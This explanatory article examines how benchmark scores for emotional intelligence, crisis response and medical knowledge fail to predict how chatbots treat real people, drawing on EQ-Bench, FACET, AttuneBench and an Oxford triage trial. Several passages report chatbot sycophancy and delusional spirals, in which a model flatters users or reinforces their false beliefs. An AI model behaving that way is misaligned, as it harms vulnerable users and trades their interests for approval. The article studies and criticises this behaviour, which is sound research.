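# Benchmark scores and how language models behave in emotional and high-stakes conversations

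## From a test score to conduct in a real conversation

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. People use them for emails, homework and code, and some also write to them about a divorce, a frightening symptom or a wish to die. Developers and outside researchers judge how well a model handles such messages mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let them compare different models, or this year's model with last year's. Models now score well on many benchmarks of emotional understanding, medical knowledge and crisis response, but some still serve people poorly in real conversations, partly because of how the tests turn replies into scores.

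### How a score arises

The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. A program checks the model's choices against an answer key, and the score is the percentage correct. This format suits questions from medical licensing exams but usually not messages from people in distress. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a set of statistics on ChatGPT use that the company updated in October 2026, has a separate class called "expressing" for messages in which a user states views or feelings and seeks no information or action. Such messages have no answer key, so test makers write a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted, and someone scores the reply against it.

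A test might include this invented message: "My husband left in March and I barely sleep. Everyone would be better off without me around." The test maker decides that a good reply should do three things and divides ten points among them. Two models reply. Reply A is kind about the separation and the sleepless nights and gives a crisis line number, but never asks about suicide. Reply B only asks about suicide, in one blunt sentence.

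| Criterion | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the person is thinking about suicide | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives a way to reach human help | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Responds to the separation and the lack of sleep | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Both replies score 50%, so the percentage alone can't distinguish them. The weights are also a judgement about what matters. The heaviest criterion here is risk exploration, which means asking a person in distress questions to learn how much danger they are in. If the test maker had given five points to the crisis line and three to the question about suicide, Reply A would have scored 70% and Reply B 30%. A full benchmark averages scores like these over hundreds or thousands of messages, which hides even more. A model could average 90% by being slightly imperfect everywhere or by failing completely in one conversation out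 of ten.

The invented test is single-turn, with one message and one reply. A multi-turn test covers an exchange of several messages, and the user's side is usually written by a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person in a given situation. Transluce, a research organisation that published an evaluation of chatbots in mental health crises in August 2026, gives two reasons for using simulated users. Simulation avoids exposing real people in crisis to a model that may fail them. It also lets researchers test many models with the same simulated person, which isn't possible with real people.

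Transluce's evaluation produced more than 50,000 conversations, far too many for clinicians to read, so a language model acted as an automated judge and scored the replies against a rubric. Once people have written the instructions and the rubric, a test like this can run from start to finish with no human in the conversation, although Transluce did check its simulated users and judges, partly against human labels.

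The worth of such a score depends partly on construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If the invented rubric checked only whether a model gave a crisis line number, it would measure that well but would be a poor test of care for a suicidal person. Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that "many evaluations fail to measure what they claim to measure".

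Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts results outside the test. To establish it, researchers need data on those results, such as what happened to people who talked to high-scoring and low-scoring models. A test can have some predictive validity but little construct validity. For example, a general-knowledge quiz with no questions about crises might rank chatbots in roughly the same order as a good crisis test, because newer models tend to be better at both.

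### Which conversations count

Here, a conversation counts as emotional when it involves the person's own feelings and life. This excludes a request for a sad short story or a quiz about how a character feels in a vignette (a written description of a person and their situation). Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) similarly defines "affective" conversations as personal exchanges that people enter out of emotional or psychological need, such as counselling, coaching, companionship or relationship advice. It excludes conversations in which people use Claude to write stories or blog posts.

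It can be hard to decide which conversations count as mental-health conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a mental-health subset of HealthBench, a public benchmark of health conversations. For this subset, clinical experts were asked to sort 791 conversations by whether the person's main need was psychiatric, and were told that reasonable people would disagree on some. The chosen definition can also greatly change the count. The medical information service epocrates reported on an assessment of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The mental-health share was 0.21% when the definition required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental-health content was enough.

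A conversation is high-stakes when a bad reply can cause serious harm. Such conversations are often calm. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) lists questions about immigration pathways, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt, and a parent can ask about a dose without sounding upset. Many emotional conversations are low-stakes, such as one about a friend forgetting a birthday. A conversation is both emotional and high-stakes when someone talks about suicide, when someone is losing touch with reality, or when a frightened person describes chest pain and wants to hear that it is nothing.

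Few studies meet both conditions, because private conversations are hard to obtain and no ethics board would let researchers put people in crisis in front of an untested system. Most studies therefore only describe the stakes, using simulated users or participants who are not themselves at risk. Even the University of Oxford trial of medical advice, which had nearly 1,300 human participants, asked them to work from scenarios doctors had written rather than from their own symptoms.

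In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. To their knowledge, it was the first in-depth study of such cases. Logs like these show what happens in a harmful conversation, but they can't show how common the harm is because they come only from people who reported it.

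### How many people bring such matters to chatbots

The main figures on the most serious conversations come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

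Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *JMIR AI*, put the suicide figure at roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people used ChatGPT each week by September 2026. At the 2025 rate, the suicide figure would then be at least 1.5 million, though the rate may have changed.

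These estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the events are so rare. Among 100,000 users, 0.15% is 150 people. If a detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the other users, it adds about 100 false alarms and makes the count two-thirds too high. Missed cases make the count too low.

The measured share of emotional and high-stakes conversations depends on how widely a study defines them. In its June 2025 study, Anthropic classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as affective, with companionship and roleplay together under 0.5%. In its April 2026 study, Anthropic found that roughly 6% of sampled conversations from March and April sought personal guidance, meaning that people asked what they should do in their own lives. The two figures don't show a doubling, because the later definition includes questions about careers (26% of the guidance conversations)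 and money (11%), many of which involve no strong feeling.

A comparable figure for ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, or more than 47 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day.

Surveys of people produce much higher numbers than counts of messages do. Moore and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and an estimate that 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and arrived at a figure of about 27%, but notes as a caution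 that the sources define such use differently.

Surveys and message counts are compatible. Someone who sends a thousand messages about spreadsheets and one about a panic attack hardly changes the share of messages that are emotional, but still answers yes when a survey asks about emotional use. This use also varies between people. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) reports that mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations among participants with more symptoms of depression, compared with 3.1% among the rest.

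Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that the work-related share of consumer requests fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. A test built around office tasks therefore covers less of what people do with ChatGPT. The decline doesn't measure emotional use, however, since requests for pictures and practical advice also grew.

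### Seven assumptions

Anyone who concludes from a high score that a chatbot will treat a distressed person well is relying on seven assumptions, most of them unstated.

1. The model uses in conversation the knowledge it shows in a test. An exam question lays out the relevant facts and asks for one thing. A person leaves facts out, adds irrelevant ones and may ask about something else entirely. A model may recognise a stroke in a textbook case and still pass over a numb arm that someone mentions halfway through a complaint about work.

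2. The test contains the situations that matter and rewards the right conduct in them. Most evaluations of mental-health conversations have concentrated on emergencies and applied broad, predefined criteria, according to OpenAI. A model could handle every emergency in such a test and do badly with the far larger number of people who are grieving, ashamed or stuck in a bad marriage.

3. Good conduct in short exchanges lasts in long ones. A model writes each reply in response to the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. By the two-hundredth message that history may hold weeks of mutual agreement about something untrue. A delusional spiral is a long exchange of this kind, in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies strengthen each other, and a test of one message cannot contain it.

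4. Test users behave like people. A simulated user may announce in its first message what a real person would take an hour to hint at, or may calm down as soon as the model offers a breathing exercise. Human participants who act out a vignette are real people, but they are not frightened.

5. The judges recognise a good reply. Clinicians, paid raters and automated judges may each prefer something different, and an automated judge may share the blind spots of the model it is marking.

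6. The tested system is the one people use. Most evaluators reach a model through its API, the interface for software developers, while the public uses an app that can add its own instructions and safeguards. In ChatGPT, for instance, OpenAI has sent some sensitive conversations to a different, safer model from the one the user started with. Time opens a gap as well. Transluce could test some older models only through the API, because their developers had already withdrawn them from the apps.

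7. A good reply leaves the person better off. A crisis number helps if someone calls it. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or of their interests, can feel like support at the time. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked otherwise. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, make the general complaint that prevailing evaluations measure what systems can do and neglect their effects on the people who use them.

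Each of the seven assumptions can fail while the others hold. A test with realistic simulated users can still mislead if the judge rewards the wrong replies or the app runs a different model from the one tested. If each assumption had an independent 90% chance of holding, all seven would hold about 48% of the time. That figure is only a rough illustration, because the real assumptions are not independent and can hold in part. A partial failure weakens the inference but doesn't invalidate it.

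Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. A test through the API may leave out safeguards that would have caught a bad reply in the app. If a rubric requires a crisis number, a reply loses points for sensibly omitting it when the user has just said they are on the phone to a counsellor. OpenAI deliberately chooses cases that are likely to produce bad replies for its internal mental-health evaluations, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that fails a tenth of such cases may fail in a much smaller share of real conversations.

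## Emotional-intelligence tests and understanding a particular person

A model with extensive knowledge of emotions may not use it when talking to someone. Emotional intelligence is a good area for checking this, because researchers have tested both whether models can name what a person feels and how they reply to that person. Psychologists commonly define emotional intelligence as the ability to perceive emotions, use them in thinking, understand them and manage them. This definition comes from John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso, and several tests for models use it.

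### Questions with an answer key

Many studies simply give models the questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. One of these, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, has 42 short items. A typical item works like this:

1. The test-taker reads that an unpleasant supervisor has left the place where Alfonso works.
2. The test-taker chooses the word for what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.
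3. The scorer compares the choice with a key. The key follows appraisal theory, which links each emotion to how a person judges an event. Relief goes with the end of something unpleasant, so "relief" earns a point and the other words earn nothing.

In other questionnaires, test-takers choose what to do in a given situation. In one item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's meeting, and the test-taker picks one of five courses of action. That test's answer key comes from a theory of conflict management. Experts chose the correct answers for another test.

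*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, scored on five emotional-intelligence tests. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the students, university staff and online workers in the original validation studies. The models led by 18 points on each of the two tests of understanding emotions, and by 26 to 30 points on the three tests of managing them.

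The models may have seen some of the questions in training, since the full item lists for three of the tests are public. But copyright protects the items of the test on regulating one's own feelings, and the models led by 30 points on that test too. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. When 467 people took an old and a new version, the two were equally difficult overall, and raters found 88% of the new situations not very similar to any of the originals. Memory alone is a poor explanation for these results. The models seem to know a great deal about what people tend to feel and what tends to help.

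Schlegel and colleagues treat this knowledge as a prerequisite for emotionally intelligent behaviour, which seems right. They also argue that a model, unlike a tired or moody person, can perform at its best in every interaction. Their study didn't test this claim, and they acknowledge that real conversations are often ambiguous and incomplete.

The answer key also covers only what people in general would feel. The test gives just one sentence about Alfonso, so "relief" is a fair answer. A real Alfonso might feel guilty because his complaint got the supervisor dismissed, or he might dread the replacement. A chatbot would have to work this out from what he wrote, or ask him.

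### EQ-Bench, EmoBench and general ability

In EQ-Bench, which Samuel Paech introduced in 2023, a model reads a short, usually tense dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions, instead of picking one word. The closer the ratings are to a set of reference ratings, the higher the score. This is more precise because a model can lose points for treating slight annoyance as fury.

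Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 400 questions in *EmoBench* by hand, in English and Chinese. Some are about what a character feels and why. Others present an emotional dilemma and require the model to choose the most effective way to handle it. The researchers designed the questions to require thorough reasoning, which makes the test harder but also makes scores depend more on general ability.

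EQ-Bench scores correlate strongly with scores on general reasoning benchmarks. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, say this makes it unclear whether EQ-Bench isolates emotional intelligence. If ten models rank in almost the same order on a test about jealousy and embarrassment as on a test about chemistry and law, the emotional test adds little information beyond the other. The higher-scoring models may be earning their points by following a long dialogue carefully and using the rating scale consistently.

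The link is much weaker among people. In the study by Schlegel and colleagues, scores on the original emotional tests had an average correlation of only 0.24 with vocabulary test scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But comparing people with models isn't quite fair, because newer models tend to do better on almost any test. The correlation among models therefore shows only that a high EQ-Bench score can't be credited to emotional skill in particular, not that EQ-Bench misses emotional skill.

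EQ-Bench's third version is closer to a conversation. In role-plays about family, relationship or workplace conflicts, the model describes what the people involved think and feel before writing its reply. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acts as the judge, comparing different models' replies in pairs, and the results are used to calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page, there are 45 role-plays, most with three user messages written in advance. These messages therefore don't depend on the model's replies.

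Published scores are patchy. LLM Stats ranks Grok 4.1 Thinking first with 1586, but lists only one other model, the ordinary Grok 4.1, with 1585. Wizwand's *Emotional Intelligence Evaluation on EQ-Bench*, a March 2026 listing, uses a different scale and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 84.9. An Elo score also reflects only how often the judge preferred one model's replies to another's, so even the top model's replies could be bad.

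### Naming a feeling and replying to it

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested both naming emotions and replying in one benchmark, FACET, which has 480 items in both English and Chinese. In the naming tasks, a model picks from 62 emotion labels and earns the point only if it matches the experts' label exactly. Other tasks with answer keys cover social judgement and how serious a crisis is. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5 came second to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the keyed tasks in both languages, scoring 54% in English and 63% in Chinese.

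Models had the most trouble with feelings that people hide. In one item, a wife has found out that her husband deleted his chats with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks on how happily he and the ex are chatting and offers to keep out of the way. The correct label is dissatisfaction or anger. No model got more than 39% of such items right in English, and GPT-5 got 32%.

The ranking changed when the models had to write replies. GPT-5 ranked last of the nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 ranked first for English replies, although it had scored only 47% on the keyed tasks in English. Excluding draws, GPT-5's English replies beat Kimi K2's in 1.4% of comparisons.

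In one FACET scenario, a woman took the day off to cook an anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift. He had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. In the benchmark's example of a poor reply, the model tells her she must be very sad and suggests talking to him. In the better example, it points out what hurt her: he remembered someone else's wife but forgot their own anniversary. Both replies acknowledge that she is upset, but only the second uses the details she gave. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

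This result should be read with caution, partly because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the nine models. It ranked its own replies only seventh in English, so it wasn't obviously favouring itself. But Lv and colleagues chose it partly because it penalised correct but formulaic replies, and they added a penalty for long ones. Those rules were likely to count against GPT-5's structured advice. GPT-5 still came second in English at helping the user cope, the task where practical advice matters most. Someone who has to make a decision by the morning might prefer its list to a warm message. FACET therefore shows that performance at naming and at replying can differ, but not which replies users would have found more helpful.

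The experts' answers are also debatable. In one item, you are the best man at a wedding and have seen the groom being promiscuous at his bachelor party. The bride, who is also your friend, asks whether you noticed anything. The experts' answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. Telling her the truth and suggesting that she talk to the groom both count as wrong, but a model could choose either without misunderstanding anyone.

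### AttuneBench

Lubrano and colleagues used participants' own reports of their moods as the answers. Eleven adults held 200 text conversations with eight older models, without knowing which model they were talking to. The software assigned each conversation a random topic from a list of 50, including debt, breakups, religion and cooking. During the conversations, participants could tag changes in their mood with 20 emotion words, rating the strength of each from 1 to 7.

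Afterwards, participants reviewed the conversation turn by turn. They answered at least ten yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it gave advice before asking any clarifying questions. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have wanted. The chatbot then received these preferences and wrote a second reply. Finally, participants wrote an ideal reply, drawing on the other two if they liked, and compared all three in pairs.

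Eleven newer models, none of which ever talked to the participants, then worked through the 200 records. At every turn, each model drafted its own reply and predicted the participant's mood tags, yes/no answers and ranking of the three replies. The drafting task is a replay evaluation, which gives a model the history of a real past conversation and scores the next reply it writes.

The composite score runs from 0 to 100. Predicting mood tags counts for 24% of it, and questions about the whole conversation count for 27%. The remaining 49% comes from the yes/no answers and the choices between replies. The drafts don't count towards the composite score.

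| Model | Composite | Preferred reply chosen | Kendall's tau | What the reply did | What the person wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 64% | +0.301 | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 54% | +0.024 | 85% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 65% | +0.338 | 84% | 77% |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 53.6 | 60% | +0.213 | 85% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 50% | −0.015 | 86% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.8 | 56% | +0.124 | 83% | 80% |
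| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 45% | −0.127 | 86% | 82% |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 52% | +0.029 | 86% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 51% | −0.030 | 84% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 47% | −0.135 | 84% | 80% |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 46% | −0.125 | 84% | 78% |

The third column shows how often a model picked the one of two replies that the participant preferred, so guessing would give 50%. Kendall's tau compares whole rankings and ranges from +1, when the model and the participant put the replies in the same order, to −1, when the order is reversed. Three replies form three pairs, and tau is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by three. If a participant ranks the replies A, B, C and the model ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is +0.33.

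The composite scores span only 4.2 points, but models with similar composites can differ substantially on individual measures. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are less than a tenth of a point apart, yet Opus 4.7 chose the preferred reply 11 percentage points more often, while GPT-5.5 was 5 points better at predicting what the person wanted on the yes/no questions. Each of these measures makes up about 16% of the composite, so the 11-point lead adds less than two points to Opus 4.7's score, and GPT-5.5's advantage offsets about half of that. AttuneBench's public leaderboard includes advice to look across the full row for this reason.

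Models' rankings on the different skills are largely independent. Opus 4.7 ranks first at choosing the preferred reply and last at predicting what the person wanted on the yes/no questions. Across all conversations and models, the correlation between naming the participant's emotions and choosing the preferred reply is close to zero. This is the most direct evidence against inferring one skill from the other, because the same person supplied both answers during the same conversation.

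The models were also poor at naming emotions. They scored between 0.11 and 0.14 out of 1 for matching the mood tags exactly, on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly added tags. The scoring is harsh because the list includes near-synonyms such as "nervous" and "jittery". Three people who tried the task on seven of the conversations scored only slightly higher, at 0.17 to 0.19. These figures aren't comparable with the 81% on the psychologists' questionnaires, but they show how much harder it is to match one person's account of their own feelings.

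All 11 models scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on judging what a reply did than on judging what the person wanted from it. Some gap is expected because the person's wishes, unlike the reply, are often unstated. Even scoring 77% to 83% on wishes may not require much insight into the individual. For example, hardly anyone wants a reply that drifts to a generic topic, so a model can get many of these questions right by relying on what people usually like.

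Choosing between three specific replies probably depends more on the individual, and most models were close to guessing. Five had a negative average tau, meaning their rankings tended to disagree with the participants'. The averages for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 were so close to zero that they show effectively no relationship, while those for GPT-5.4, Qwen and Grok 4 were more clearly negative.

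In a smaller run of 25 conversations, the models also received the participant's psychological profile and starting mood, but most models' composite scores didn't improve. Opus 4.7 chose the preferred reply 70% of the time in that run, its best result.

According to AttuneBench's plain-language guide, Qwen was the strongest model on questions about the whole conversation but the weakest on the replies it wrote, scoring 9 points below the next-lowest model. Mistral Large, another of the 11 models, judged the replies, and Lubrano and colleagues treat the scores it gave as supplementary.

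### How far the AttuneBench results go

The study had only 11 participants, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. One of the two Opus models was best at choosing the preferred reply for seven of the 11, so the result doesn't depend on a single prolific person. All 11 lived in the US and spoke English as their first language, so the result could differ for people from elsewhere.

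The conversations were also less intense than many that people start themselves. Participants were paid to discuss assigned topics and could ask for a different topic if one distressed them. Most conversations had only five or six exchanges, and the benchmark wasn't built to cover crises. All 11 models were worse at tracking the moods of the five participants with mental health diagnoses. This matters because people with more symptoms of depression bring up mental health with ChatGPT more often. But five people is a small sample, and Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the list of emotion words suited these five less well.

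The ranking task is also flawed because one of the three replies is the participant's own rewrite, which they are likely to prefer, having just written it as their ideal reply. A model could do well by identifying which reply a human wrote. The negative scores might come partly from models ranking the more polished, machine-written replies higher. That would be a real mismatch with the participants' preferences, but a narrower problem than failing to understand the participants.

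People's preferences may also be unstable. One of the three people in the human trial was by chance given a conversation of their own from weeks earlier, and matched their original choices on 60% of pairs. This is only one conversation, but if that figure is typical, Opus 4.7's 65% may be close to the best possible score. Inconsistent answers would pull every model's score towards 50%, but wouldn't by themselves push it lower. Predicting what a stranger wants to hear is also hard for humans. The three people chose the preferred reply 50%, 63% and 72% of the time.

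### When the preferred reply is not the best one

Suppose a man writes that his girlfriend hasn't answered his messages for three hours, and asks whether he should turn up at her office. He wants to hear yes. A model that predicts this rightly gets the point in AttuneBench, because the task is to predict his choice. But the point doesn't show whether the model would tell him to go, so a model with a high score could give good advice or be sycophantic.

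Knowing what he wants still helps a model that is going to disagree with him. The model can acknowledge that the silence is worrying him before it suggests waiting until the evening. In many everyday conversations, the person also knows best whether they want advice or just someone to listen. Some of the questions participants answered were about which reply took the situation more seriously or better respected their ability to decide, not just which was nicer.

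This defence weakens as the stakes rise. Lubrano and colleagues say that a high score shows that a model accurately predicts participants' preferences, but does not establish that it is safe for vulnerable people. Someone thinking about suicide may prefer a reply that avoids the subject, and a benchmark built on such preferences would then mark that reply as correct even though it does not ask about the person's risk.

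## A model's medical knowledge and what people get from it

Medical questions usually have clearer right answers than questions about feelings, so researchers can check whether people reach the right answer after consulting a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They tested models alone and people using the same models on the same ten medical cases. They then checked whether results from exam questions or simulated patients would have predicted how well the people did.

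### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key. The vignettes also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

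Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions they based it on. Most worked through two vignettes, which gave 600 answers per group.

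When the researchers gave the models the full vignettes and the same two questions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition 47% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. People with a chatbot therefore did worse at naming a relevant condition than people who mostly searched the web. No chatbot group differed significantly from the controls in choosing the right course of action. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

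The participants didn't necessarily notice this. When Bean and colleagues surveyed them afterwards, GPT-4o users were more likely than controls to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% probably overstates the loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well list more. Scores for choosing a course of action don't have this problem, because each answer was a single option. GPT-4o alone chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, well above its users. Llama 3 alone chose correctly in 48.8%, which wasn't significantly better than its users, so even participants who followed its advice perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place.

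### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the information was lost. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full vignette, but in 65.7% when it talked to participants. The participants' final answers included one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

Out of 100 cases, GPT-4o could name a relevant condition in about 95 and did so in conversation in about 66, but its users wrote one down in 34 at most. This means GPT-4o failed to mention a relevant condition it could have named in about 29 cases, and users failed to write one down after GPT-4o had mentioned one in at least 31 more. The second number may be higher, because some participants may have thought of a relevant condition that GPT-4o never mentioned.

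| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Command R+, which searches the web before it answers, did worst of the three models when tested alone and best in conversation with users, but its users' final answers contained the fewest relevant conditions. The gaps between the models in conversation are within the margin of error, so that ranking is uncertain, but doing well at one step didn't guarantee a good result at the next.

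The researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette, to see what went wrong before a model mentioned the right condition. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones vignette told Command R+ about stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came back, and the model suggested indigestion. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to cover. One deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

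The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer at first but added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, though every participant in the trial lived in the UK. Some participants successfully redirected the conversation after a mistake.

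Two participants given the same vignette, about bleeding around the brain, got very different advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints both messages. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. The other also described a stiff neck and trouble with light, but added that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room.

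These messages are similar but not medically identical. Sudden onset is an important sign of a brain bleed, so GPT-4o had a reason to respond differently. Its advice to the first participant was still bad, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which GPT-4o mentioned to the second participant. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache started.

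### Choosing among the suggestions

A model's correct suggestion is only useful if the person can pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants listed in their final answers. Someone choosing at random from the models' suggestions would therefore have done almost as well. Two participants seemed to judge the advice by how it was delivered, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

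Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested the step from advice to decision separately. Their 600 participants in Germany each read a real patient's description of their own symptoms and judged whether the symptoms called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then read a ready-made reply from ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, and judged again. ChatGPT had received the whole description, so participants could not leave anything out.

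Participants who read ChatGPT's reply were right 54.8% of the time before reading it and 54.2% after. Those who read Ada's improved from 53.2% to 64.5%, so people can benefit from automated advice, at least when they don't have to get it through a conversation. ChatGPT's advice may not have helped because it was no more accurate than participants' first judgement, so the result doesn't prove that they misunderstood it. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used the two systems themselves. Some complained about generic responses or felt overwhelmed by too much information, so the way a system presents its advice probably matters too.

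### Could exam questions have predicted this?

The Oxford researchers compared the trial's results with the models' scores on MedQA, a popular benchmark made from medical licensing exam questions. They selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the vignettes. For each model and vignette, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with its users' accuracy on the vignette, which gave 30 comparisons across three models and ten vignettes.

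The models usually passed the exam questions, which have a pass mark of about 60%. Their exam accuracy was higher than their users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and at choosing an action in 26. A model's exam scores on different illnesses were also largely uncorrelated with how well its users did on them. This matters more for a benchmark than the gap in accuracy, since a multiple-choice exam is expected to be easier. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

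This is strong evidence that an exam score can't replace a test with people, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. Some of the exam scores are based on only a few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain), and such noisy scores would hide part of any real correlation. The comparison is also mostly between illnesses. With only three models, the trial can't show whether a model with a much higher exam score would help people more, which is what someone choosing between chatbots would want to know.

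### Simulated patients did better than people

The researchers then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. They instructed it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use plain language and consult the model under test before answering the two questions. It did this ten times for each combination of model and vignette, producing 300 conversations.

These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, much better than the human participants did. One likely reason is that a language model told to act as if it has no medical knowledge still has that knowledge, and may mention, without being asked, the important symptoms that human participants often left out.

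A test that is too easy can still be useful if it shows which cases are harder. To check this, the researchers plotted the simulated patients' accuracy on each vignette against the human participants' accuracy and fitted a straight line for each model, whose slope is the regression coefficient. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one vignette than on another, people also did 10 points better on average. With a slope of 0.33, people did only 3.3 points better. With a slope of 0, the simulated result doesn't help predict the human one.

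| Model consulted | Slope for the right course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

GPT-4o is the only model whose slope for the course of action is clearly above zero once the margin of error is included. No model shows any sign of a useful relationship for naming conditions. A developer who used these simulated patients to find the illnesses its chatbot handled worst could easily have picked the wrong ones.

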